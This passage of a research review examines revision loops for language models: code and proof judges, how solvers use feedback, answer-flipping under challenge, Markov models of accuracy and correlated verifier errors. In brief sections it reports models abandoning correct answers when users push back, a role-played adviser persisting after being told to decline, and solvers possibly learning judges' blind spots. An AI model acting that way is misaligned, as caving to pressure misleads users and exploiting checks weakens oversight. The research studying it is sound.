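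Newer judges read code more carefully, especially when they can explore the rest of the software. Ugare and Chandra gave Claude Opus 4.5 access to a project's files, without letting it run them, and had it predict whether two proposed repairs would have the same test results. In one case, both repairs were meant to print the last two digits of a year, but one used a command called `format`, which the project had redefined to accept only dates, so that repair would crash. With a simple prompt, the judge treated `format` as the usual command and missed the difference.

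The researchers' remedy was a template that requires the judge to state what each repair changes, trace what happens in every test and cite evidence from the code. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, this raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, though the judge took nearly three times as many steps. On 200 repairs written by an agent, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 93.0%. For these repairs, the judge could read the correct repair and the new tests, which a solver working on an unfixed bug would not have. In its remaining mistakes, the judge sometimes guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or noticed a real difference but dismissed it as unimportant.

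Even a careful model can misunderstand a bug report, and it cannot detect the error if it reviews its repair with the same interpretation. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) tries to avoid this by giving a model the repair without the bug report and asking it to work out what problem the repair would solve. The system then compares this problem with the original report and uses any differences to guide the revision, without running tests.

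### Letting the judge run the code

A judge can also run the program before it decides. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4, and asked judges to pick the better program. A judge based on GPT-4o was right in 38% of pairs when it only read the programs, and in 72% when it could use a tool that ran them and wrote extra tests. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the figure rose from 31% to 71%.

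Guessing would have scored 50%, so between a third and a half of these gains only brought the judges up to chance. The researchers suggest that the judges may have preferred GPT-4's style to that of the reference solutions. Running the code removed this preference, but the judges still chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of pairs. On simple programs, where most judges had been right more than 97% of the time, the tool lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Tools also gave mixed results in mathematics. On a set of difficult word problems, the best judge without tools did better than every judge with them.

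A more accurate verdict does not guarantee a better revision. He et al. note that judges' critiques in the JETTS benchmark did little to improve code.

### Mathematics and code compared

The table compares the checks used in the two subjects.

| Check | What it examines | Does partial credit mean anything? | Can the solver use it during revision? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: matching the final answer | Whether the answer equals the reference | No | Rarely, because a new problem has no reference answer | It accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning |
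| Mathematics: a judge reading the proof | Each step of the argument | Yes, if the judge can tell a small gap from a fatal error | Yes | It misses subtle errors or rejects correct proofs, depending partly on the prompt |
| Mathematics: Lean | Whether a formal proof follows from the axioms | No, but error messages show which step failed | Yes, if someone can state the problem formally | The formal statement may not mean what its author intended |
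| Code: test cases | Outputs for chosen inputs | Only weakly, because a program that needs a complete rewrite can pass most tests | Yes, except for hidden tests | Inadequate tests accept faulty programs, and wrong tests reject correct ones |
| Code: a judge reading the program | Whether the code seems to do what the task requires | Sometimes, because the judge may recognize a program that needs only a small repair | Yes | It misreads the logic or the task, or lacks the surrounding code |

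## What the solver does with the feedback

A revision can fail because the feedback was bad or because the solver made poor use of good feedback, and the revised answer alone doesn't show which happened. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, critiques from a large open model, Qwen3-235B, raised accuracy from 0% to 17% on problems that the solver had failed. The remaining failures could be due to the critiques or to how the solver used them.

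Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the solver feedback they know is correct. Tyen and colleagues gave it only the location of the first mistake, but a fair test of the solver needs fuller feedback.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave solvers much more help:

1. The solver answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, a feedback writer compares it with the correct answer and, in five of the nine tasks, with a full worked solution.
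3. The writer explains what went wrong without revealing the answer. A filter masks the answer if it slips through.
4. The solver reads all its earlier attempts with the feedback on them and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

The program stops as soon as an answer is right, so the solver never has a chance to spoil a correct one.

The feedback had three levels of detail. The simplest only stated that the answer was wrong. At the next level, the solver wrote its own feedback while able to see the correct answer, and at the most detailed level, GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. The tasks were competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice exams and the multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and base 16. The solvers were Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all released between December 2024 and April 2025.

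Detailed feedback helped a great deal. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of GPT-4.1 mini's feedback over the bare statement after the last round.

| Solver | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to eight to ten problems. Even so, the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback. On GPQA, the gap was 3 to 8 points. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

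Each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that ruled out every rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Maverick's accuracy was only about 86% after ten rounds of feedback. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options. In base-16 multiplication, the feedback included the intermediate products and hid only the final sum, but no solver scored above 20%.

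To find out why some questions remained unsolved, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read Claude 3.7's attempts at them. It attributed between 63% and 100% of the failures, depending on the task, to the solver not following clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. But this category probably includes cases where the solver lacked the knowledge or skill to follow the feedback. In the paper's example, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the agricultural revolution of the twentieth century. Told to identify the crop that first showed dramatic improvements in yield, it answers wheat again. The feedback doesn't include the missing fact, and wheat is the usual textbook example, so this isn't a clear case of a solver ignoring feedback.

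Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes and found little support for any of them:

- **Confidence.** Solvers that gave their first answer a high probability were no less likely to correct it.
- **Familiarity.** Questions about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages were neither easier nor harder to correct.
- **Length of the reasoning.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
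- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of all the GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, only 7% defeated all three.

Making the solver's output more random in each round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. This suggests repetition was part of the problem.

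### Newer models

In the nearest equivalent with newer models, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words. A program checked each draft and reported every remaining violation, such as how many words to cut, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Qwen3.7 Plus did so in 69.0%, compared with 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

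The strongest models of 2026 can therefore follow exact feedback almost perfectly when the task is easy to understand. The test doesn't show that they would use a critique of a difficult proof equally well.

First drafts did not explain the differences between models. When both models started from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B reached the exact length in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. Some models made systematic errors, such as adding words when asked to but cutting hardly any.

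Most failed runs also contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on six small models that use software tools. After a command failed, the models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, although they would never have chosen it before the attempt. Most of this effect came from the command's presence in the prompt, regardless of the error message that followed, so a record of failed attempts can make a solver more likely to copy them.

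Deleting the record only partly solves the problem. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues removed the earlier dialogue from runs that had begun to repeat themselves, Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round, but only 11 points more likely to succeed in the end. The record can also contain useful information. In *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered the success rate on medical questions by 14 points.

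Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether 842 revisions by recent models had done what the feedback asked. It rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs, instructed to decline other topics, but it answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After being told it should have declined, it kept its argument through all five attempts and changed only which painting job it recommended. On programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

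Many revisions that addressed everything in the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous answer had met. This happened more often in tasks with many separate requirements than in programming. When a critique lists only faults, the solver has to work out what it must keep.

### How much the feedback reveals

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much different amounts of information help models correct answers. They had a model plant a small error in each of the answers to 500 difficult requests, mainly about programming and mathematics. For instance, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts. Two other models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated comments from a user. This table shows the percentage of planted errors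 that they fixed.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is an error | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the error is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The weaker model gained much more, presumably because it missed more of the errors on its own. With comments extracted from real conversations, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable, because the model that judged whether a problem was fixed often disagreed with human annotators.

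A judge may fail to recognize these improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when it received feedback, then asked the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the revisions made with and without feedback. It chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases, and otherwise preferred the faulty answer or declared a tie. Judges also tended to reward stylistic changes more than substantive corrections. A loop that lets a judge choose between drafts may therefore discard a correct revision.

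Feedback is especially useful when it contains information about how the answer will be assessed. On tasks that required specialist knowledge, Yen and colleagues measured what share of the requirements missed in the first answer were met in the best later attempt. The share was 73.8% with critiques from a model that could see the marking criteria and 36.8% with critiques from a model that couldn't, which was almost the same as the 36.5% for new attempts without feedback.

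In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between revising with and without feedback. They used 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten items. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 18.7% to 98.4% over five turns when the feedback listed the items it had missed. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. The near-perfect scores partly reflect the design, since the items listed in the feedback also determined the score.

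More detailed feedback does not always help the solver. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of a set of puzzles when it received suggestions for its next move and a prompt that encouraged it to search. With a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning, its results got steadily worse as the feedback became more detailed. A verdict alone can also be enough if the solver can work out the rest. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher over five attempts when it knew that its earlier programs had failed than when it made five independent attempts.

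### Revising without new information

If feedback helps by supplying information, a solver that only rereads its own answer might be expected to gain nothing. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that such a revision amounts to generating another answer. In their experiment, models and people answered a question, then saw an earlier answer, with no other information, and could keep or change it. The people were crowdworkers in India without special expertise.

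There were three tasks. In the first, participants read a film review and guessed the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. In the second, they saw an answer to a mathematics problem and chose which of four explanations would lead to it. In the third, they answered questions about the timing and order of events. The film columns give the mean squared error, so lower is better, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

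| Participant | Film, before | Film, after | Explanation, before | Explanation, after | Events, before | Events, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 | 1.86 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 | 2.24 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 49.2 | 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 | 2.06 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 2.02 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 | 1.94 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 52.0 |
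| People, on average | 2.43 | 2.00 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 38.2 | 40.0 |

People improved on every task, while every model got worse at guessing film ratings and changed little on the other tasks. On the explanation task, GPT-5-mini lost 0.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 1.1.

The researchers then compared revised answers with fresh answers to the same questions, over ten runs. On the explanation task, four of the five original models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when it revised. This supports the idea that a revision amounts to a new draw. On film ratings, all five models did clearly worse when they revised than when they answered afresh. Part of that loss came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. The loss shrank when the prompt told the model to change a rating only if it found a specific error.

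#### The information argument

Let *x* be the problem, *y*₁ the solver's first answer and *y*\* the correct answer. The solver produced *y*₁ from *x* and some random choices, so *y*₁ contains nothing about *y*\* that *x* and the solver's existing knowledge did not already provide. In the notation of information theory,

*I*(*y*\*; *y*₁ | *x*) = 0.

An ideal reasoner who knows *x* therefore learns nothing about *y*\* from seeing *y*₁. Feedback from a test or a person who knows the answer can add information about *y*\*.

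Tao and colleagues measure the gain from a revision as

gain = log₂ *p*₂ − log₂ *p*₁,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of a correct answer before and after it. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 is a gain of one bit. The researchers acknowledge that this only restates the change in accuracy, so it isn't separate evidence for their theory.

The argument's weakness is that language models are not ideal reasoners. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so the solver usually lacks computation rather than information. If the task is to find the prime factors of 8,051, a first answer of 83 × 97 adds no information in the technical sense, but the solver can confirm it with one multiplication. Extra computation can also improve an answer without new data, because the solver could notice a mistake in its working or try a different method.

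Some of the evidence supports this. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to AIME problems unaided. Tao and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 answered 54.8% of the questions about events correctly when it revised and 53.0% when it started afresh. This difference was statistically significant, although Tao and colleagues state that no model improved significantly. People improved too, but some may have been revising other people's answers, which would have given them a second opinion.

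The argument is more convincing for film ratings, because a review doesn't fully determine the rating its writer chose. It also applies to facts the solver never learned, since it can't produce them by thinking longer.

Models could often identify their doubtful answers. On the explanation task, they changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. To test whether they could also find the right answer, the researchers gave them accurate feedback on whether each first answer was correct. Choosing at random among the three remaining explanations would have corrected a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%, but the weaker models, Mistral and Llama, did worse than chance, correcting only 17%.

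### The same error in someone else's words

Tao and colleagues' prompt described every earlier answer as another annotator's, even when the model had written it. This may matter because models corrected Tsui's planted errors more readily when the errors seemed to come from someone else. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect more precisely by keeping the wording identical.

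They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked it to check that reasoning and name any mistake. In other versions, the prompt also presented the statement as a message from the user, a calculator's output or an entry in a memory supplied by the system. The table shows the percentage of 30 arithmetic problems in which each of four models explicitly rejected the statement.

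| Model | Own reasoning only | Also from the user | Also from a calculator | Also in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

The effect seems to depend on the extra copy's apparent source, not just on the attention it draws to the statement. When Chen and colleagues put the second copy in Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could easily be chance. Separating the copy with neutral tags raised the rate to 40.0%, still far below the 70.0% for memory.

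The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. Models often recalculated the correct value without mentioning the false one, so the labels affected whether they reported the error more than whether they could solve the problem. The researchers had chosen problems on which the model had failed to correct the planted error. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the statement every time, whatever its source. For less thorough models, the results suggest presenting a solver's work to the judge as someone else's text, even when the same model plays both roles.

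### Giving up a correct answer

A solver can also accept feedback too readily. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged every reply, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The researchers called this the FlipFlop effect.

The wording of the challenge strongly affected accuracy. "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9 points. Claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by 22.8 points.

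All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but they still lost accuracy. Before the challenge, GPT-4 got about 88 of every 100 questions right. It then gave up about 10% of those right answers, or nine, and changed about 30% of its 12 wrong answers, or four. Even if all four became correct, it would still have lost five correct answers overall. An indiscriminate challenge can do more damage to a better solver because the solver has more right answers to lose.

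Those models are long out of date, but the fault persists. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained to solve chemistry problems. When told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, telling the model it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points early in training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points at the end. The drop was largest after preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. If the judge in a revision loop mistakenly rejected correct answers, such a solver would replace many of them with wrong ones.

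## How accuracy changes over rounds, and when to stop

Each round of revision repairs some wrong answers and breaks some correct ones. Let the retention rate *c* be the probability that a correct answer is still correct after one round, and the repair rate *r* the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If a share *a*ₜ of the answers is correct after *t* rounds, the share after the next round is

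*a*ₜ₊₁ = *c* · *a*ₜ + *r* · (1 − *a*ₜ).

This is a two-state Markov chain. An answer is either correct or wrong, and its chance of changing depends only on which of the two it is now. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, so that *r*(1 − *a*) = (1 − *c*)*a*. Solving for *a* gives the limit:

*a*\* = *r* / (1 − *c* + *r*).

The starting accuracy does not appear in this formula. It affects only the accuracy on the way to the limit, because each round multiplies the distance from the limit by *c* − *r*.

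| Retention and repair rates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.9, *r* = 0.3 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 61% | 75% |
| *c* = 0.7, *r* = 0.15 | 10% | 21% | 26% | 29% | 33% |
| *c* = 0.7, *r* = 0.15 | 80% | 59% | 47% | 41% | 33% |

The first two rows use rates that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose to simulate a strong and a weak critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The weak critic triples the accuracy of a solver that starts at 10%, but it would greatly lower the accuracy of one that starts at 80%.

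A round raises accuracy only if *r* is greater than (1 − *c*) · *a*/(1 − *a*). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the factor *a*/(1 − *a*) is 3 for a solver that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a round that breaks more than one in 19 correct answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 open models repaired wrong answers and broke correct ones when they revised once without outside information. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers on GSM8K and broke 44 of its 230 correct ones, so its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. Llama 3.1 70B repaired 122 of its 349 wrong answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and broke 159 of its 2,921 correct ones, so its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%.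 Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The 70B model broke only 5% of its correct answers, compared with 19% for the 8B model, but it lost accuracy because many more of its answers were correct to begin with. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

Many studies report only the accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to calculate a limit. Reitich cites a test by Huang, Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. The revision may have made 8 correct answers wrong and fixed none of the 9 errors, or made 17 wrong and fixed all 9.

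Sometimes it is best to stop before the first revision. Zhang trained classifiers to decide whether to revise an answer, using features of the first answer such as the solver's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal inference, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising only the selected answers lost the whole gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

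### How well the formula predicts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the formula and tested it. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions are close to the measured accuracy in the cases they show, which include eight models on BoolQ and one model on eight datasets. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. When they asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a lower limit, as the formula predicts for a prompt that makes a solver abandon correct answers.

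This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, reported no numerical measure of the fit, and showed for only one model that the rates stay nearly constant. Their set-up also suits the theory, because the solver saw only its latest answer. In a loop like Self-Refine, where the prompt also contains every earlier draft and critique, the history can change the rates.

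The formula also treats all problems alike. Suppose every answer starts out wrong, correct answers stay correct, and each round repairs 60% of the remaining wrong answers on half of the problems and none on the other half. The average repair rate in the first round is 30%, so the formula predicts accuracies of 30%, 51% and 66% after the first three rounds, with a limit of 100%. The actual accuracies are 30%, 42% and 47%, with a limit of 50%. The average repair rate falls after each round because a larger share of the remaining errors is on problems where the solver can't repair its answers.

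Xie and colleagues' measurements show a shortfall of this kind. They trained a critic for programming problems, and its feedback raised the solver's accuracy from 7.9% to 11.8% after one round, 14.2% after two and 15.2% after three. If the first-round rates of *r* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.89 had held, accuracy would have reached 15.0% after the second round and 17.8% after the third, with a limit of 32%. The gap may be due to differences between problems or to the critic's false acceptances, since the loop stopped revising any program that the critic accepted.

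Most of the gain also came early in other experiments. Tao and colleagues let models revise up to five times and found almost no further gain after the first revision. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and very few after that, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving until the third round, when they had corrected 68% and 61% of theirs. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

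In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer loop, in which an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked and revised its answers for 80 rounds. They used nine AIME problems that the model could not solve even by majority vote. On two problems, accuracy rose quickly to a high level. On two others, it soon levelled off with many answers still wrong, and on a fifth it rose slowly throughout. A single pair of rates cannot describe all of these curves.

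Reitich tested other ways the rates might change. In one experiment, a model solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's solution. The average rates predicted its accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points when the mix of easy and hard problems stayed the same, but the predictions were off by 7.1 points on average when all the problems had the same difficulty. The rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Llama 3.2 broke 28 of 357 programs that already passed their tests when it revised them, and 100 when the prompt also contained material written by another model.

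### Adding the judge

The repair and retention rates combine the work of the judge and the solver. To separate them, suppose the solver revises only the answers that the judge flags, and the judge examines every answer again in each round. Four probabilities then determine the outcome:

- *d*, the detection rate, is the chance that the judge flags a wrong answer.
- *u* is the chance that the solver mends a wrong answer after the judge flags it.
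- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that the judge flags a correct answer.
- *h* is the chance that the solver breaks a correct answer after the judge flags it.

A repair requires both detection and mending, so *r* = *du*. A breakage requires both a false alarm and a harmful revision, so 1 − *c* = *fh*. Substituting these into the formula for the limit gives

*a*\* = *du* / (*du* + *fh*).

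With *d* = 0.8, *u* = 0.4, *h* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2, the limit is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. If *f* rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.15), or 68%. A solver that starts at 75% would improve with the first judge and get worse with the second, although both judges detect the same share of errors. The limit depends only on the ratio of *du* to *fh*, so doubling the false-alarm rate lowers it as much as halving the detection rate.

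If the judge never raises a false alarm, accuracy approaches 100% over the rounds for any detection rate above zero, provided that the solver has some chance of fixing each error. Yang and colleagues confirmed that accuracy climbs far higher when a perfect judge keeps correct answers from being changed. This helps explain why the perfect checker in Stechly and colleagues' experiments was so effective even when it gave no explanation.

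The value of *h* can be so small that false alarms do almost no harm. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (June 2026), Xu, Quan and Freitas studied a loop that translates informal arguments into formal ones, with a proof checker and several judges examining each draft. They reviewed a sample of the results by hand and found that, for 16% of the university-level mathematics problems, at least one check rejected a correct first draft. Revision broke none of these drafts. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences, the checks rejected a correct first draft for 24% of problems, and revision broke a correct draft for 8% of problems.

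The false-alarm rate also varies widely with the material. The judge that looked for missing claims wrongly flagged 0.3% of correct items in the mathematics and 47.5% in e-SNLI. A limit based on rates from one kind of problem can therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

Most loops stop as soon as the judge accepts an answer. The judge's precision then depends on the share *a* of drafts that are correct:

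precision = *a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)].

With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, the judge accepts 80% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the drafts are correct, 80% of the accepted ones are correct. If only a tenth are correct, the judge accepts 8 correct drafts and 18 wrong ones out of every 100, so 31% of the accepted ones are correct.

Later rounds improve on this because the solver corrects some of the rejected drafts. With *u* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.3 as before, and no limit on the number of rounds, a solver that starts at 10% accuracy finishes at 64%, and one that starts at 80% finishes at 90%. The 84% limit for a loop that never stops falls between these two results. Stopping early makes a false acceptance permanent, but it also protects a correct answer from later false alarms, so it favours solvers that are usually right from the start.

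A stricter rule is to accept a draft only after it passes several checks. Huang and Yang's pipeline requires five passes, and DeepSeekMath-V2 requires 64. If the checks are independent, a correct draft passes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and a wrong draft with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. When a tenth of the drafts are correct, requiring five passes instead of one raises precision from 31% to 99%, but the judge rejects two thirds of the correct drafts. In the full loop, over 99% of the final answers would be correct, and the solver would need an average of 6.8 drafts per problem instead of 2.6.

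Liu and colleagues tried the nine hard problems with Huang and Yang's stopping rule, which also ends the loop after ten consecutive failures. The loop solved two. They solved five when they ignored the verdicts, ran 64 loops for the full 80 rounds and took a majority vote over the last ten answers from each. The rule had failed mostly by ending loops too soon, though it also accepted some wrong answers.

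They also showed mathematically when five passes are too few. If a wrong answer passes a single check with probability *m*, it passes five independent checks with probability *m*⁵. When *m*⁵ is at least as large as the chance that a revision corrects the answer, each round is at least as likely to accept the wrong answer as to correct it, so a loop that starts with a wrong answer ends with a correct one at most half the time. With *m* = 0.6, this happens if a revision has less than about an 8% chance of correcting the answer, which is plausible for a hard problem.

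Majority voting can pick the correct answer even when most answers are wrong, because the correct answers all match while the wrong ones differ from each other. But it uses many tokens, roughly 10 million for a single loop on one of the problems. It also requires short final answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for proofs.

### Why repeated checks repeat mistakes

The figure of 99% depends on the checks being independent, and checks by the same judge rarely are. If a judge accepts a false lemma because it gets a theorem wrong, it will probably get the theorem wrong again in the next check. The wording of its reports varies randomly, but the cause of the error remains.

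A few such blind spots can undo the benefit of repeated checks. Suppose a tenth of drafts are correct and a single check still passes 20% of wrong drafts overall, including 1% with an error that the judge always misses. Requiring a draft to pass five checks then gives a precision of 78%, compared with 99% if there were no blind spot. If the judge always misses the error in 10% of wrong drafts, precision is only 27%, below the 31% from a single check. This happens because the extra checks reject many correct drafts through independent false alarms, while the wrong drafts in the blind spot pass every time.

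*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated verdicts. A majority vote of five independent checks raised balanced accuracy from 66% to 77%. When the checks shared errors caused by the prompt, the gain fell from 11 percentage points to 5. When the errors were deliberately aligned to do the most harm, five checks were about one point less accurate than a single check.

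Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent checks,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors. However large *n* is, *n*ₑ never exceeds 1/*ρ*. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) estimates *ρ* at 0.53 for a verifier's errors on eight attempts at the same problem, so the eight verdicts are worth only 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for errors that depended only on formatting, but high for answers such as fractions and intervals, which are harder to interpret. In a revision loop, a new draft may therefore be no better protected against an old misjudgment.

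Using different judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were statistically equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The models shared a tendency to see contradictions, and half of the wrong labels on these items were "contradiction". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 ratings on which a cheaper, specialised scoring model was confident and wrong. Language model judges gave the same wrong rating in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from their general rating habits. A solver that adapts to the judge may also come to make mistakes that the judge misses, which would make the errors even less independent.

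### What an extra check can do

Xu and colleagues derived bounds on what an additional check can do to the share of problems that end with an answer that passes but is wrong. Call this share *w*, and let *k* be the share that end with a correct answer that passes. The new check would wrongly reject a share *f* of those correct answers and wrongly pass a share *m* of those wrong ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the new share of passing but wrong answers, *w*′, satisfies

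*mw* ≤ *w*′ ≤ *w* + *kf*.

Suppose a loop ends with a correct answer on 60% of problems and accepts a wrong answer on 20%. After adding a check that rejects 10% of correct answers (*f* = 0.1) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (*m* = 0.3), the share of problems that end with an accepted wrong answer (*w*) will be between 6% and 26%. It can rise because the check may reject a correct answer, and the loop may then accept a wrong one in a later round. A check that never rejects a correct answer cannot increase *w*.

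In a real loop, a new check also changes the feedback and so the later drafts, and the bounds do not account for this. Xu and colleagues tested the effect by removing checks one at a time. Without the judge that compared each formal statement with its source, *w* rose from 9.0% to 15.2% on the university mathematics and from 10.7% to 28.0% on e-SNLI. The judge of the reasoning chain was much less useful on e-SNLI. Removing it raised *w* only to 13.0%, and the share of problems with a passing answer rose from 50% to 64% because this judge had been rejecting many correct drafts.

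The experiments also suggest a reason to stop, since revisions soon begin to repeat earlier drafts. On e-SNLI, 99% of first revisions produced a new draft, but only 39% of second revisions did. Xu and colleagues ended a run after three steps without progress, and pass rates were nearly the same when they ran all five permitted steps instead.

### Stopping with a guaranteed error rate

None of these rules guarantees how often the loop will accept a wrong answer. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (October 2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, propose one that does. In its basic form, for a loop that stops at the first acceptance, it works as follows:

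1. Collect past runs of the loop on similar problems, with the judge's scores and the true correctness of every draft.
2. In each round of a new run, estimate how many times more common the judge's latest scores are among correct drafts than among wrong ones. Call this ratio *L*. Calculate the same ratio, *L*ᵢ, for each of the *N* wrong drafts from that round of the past runs.
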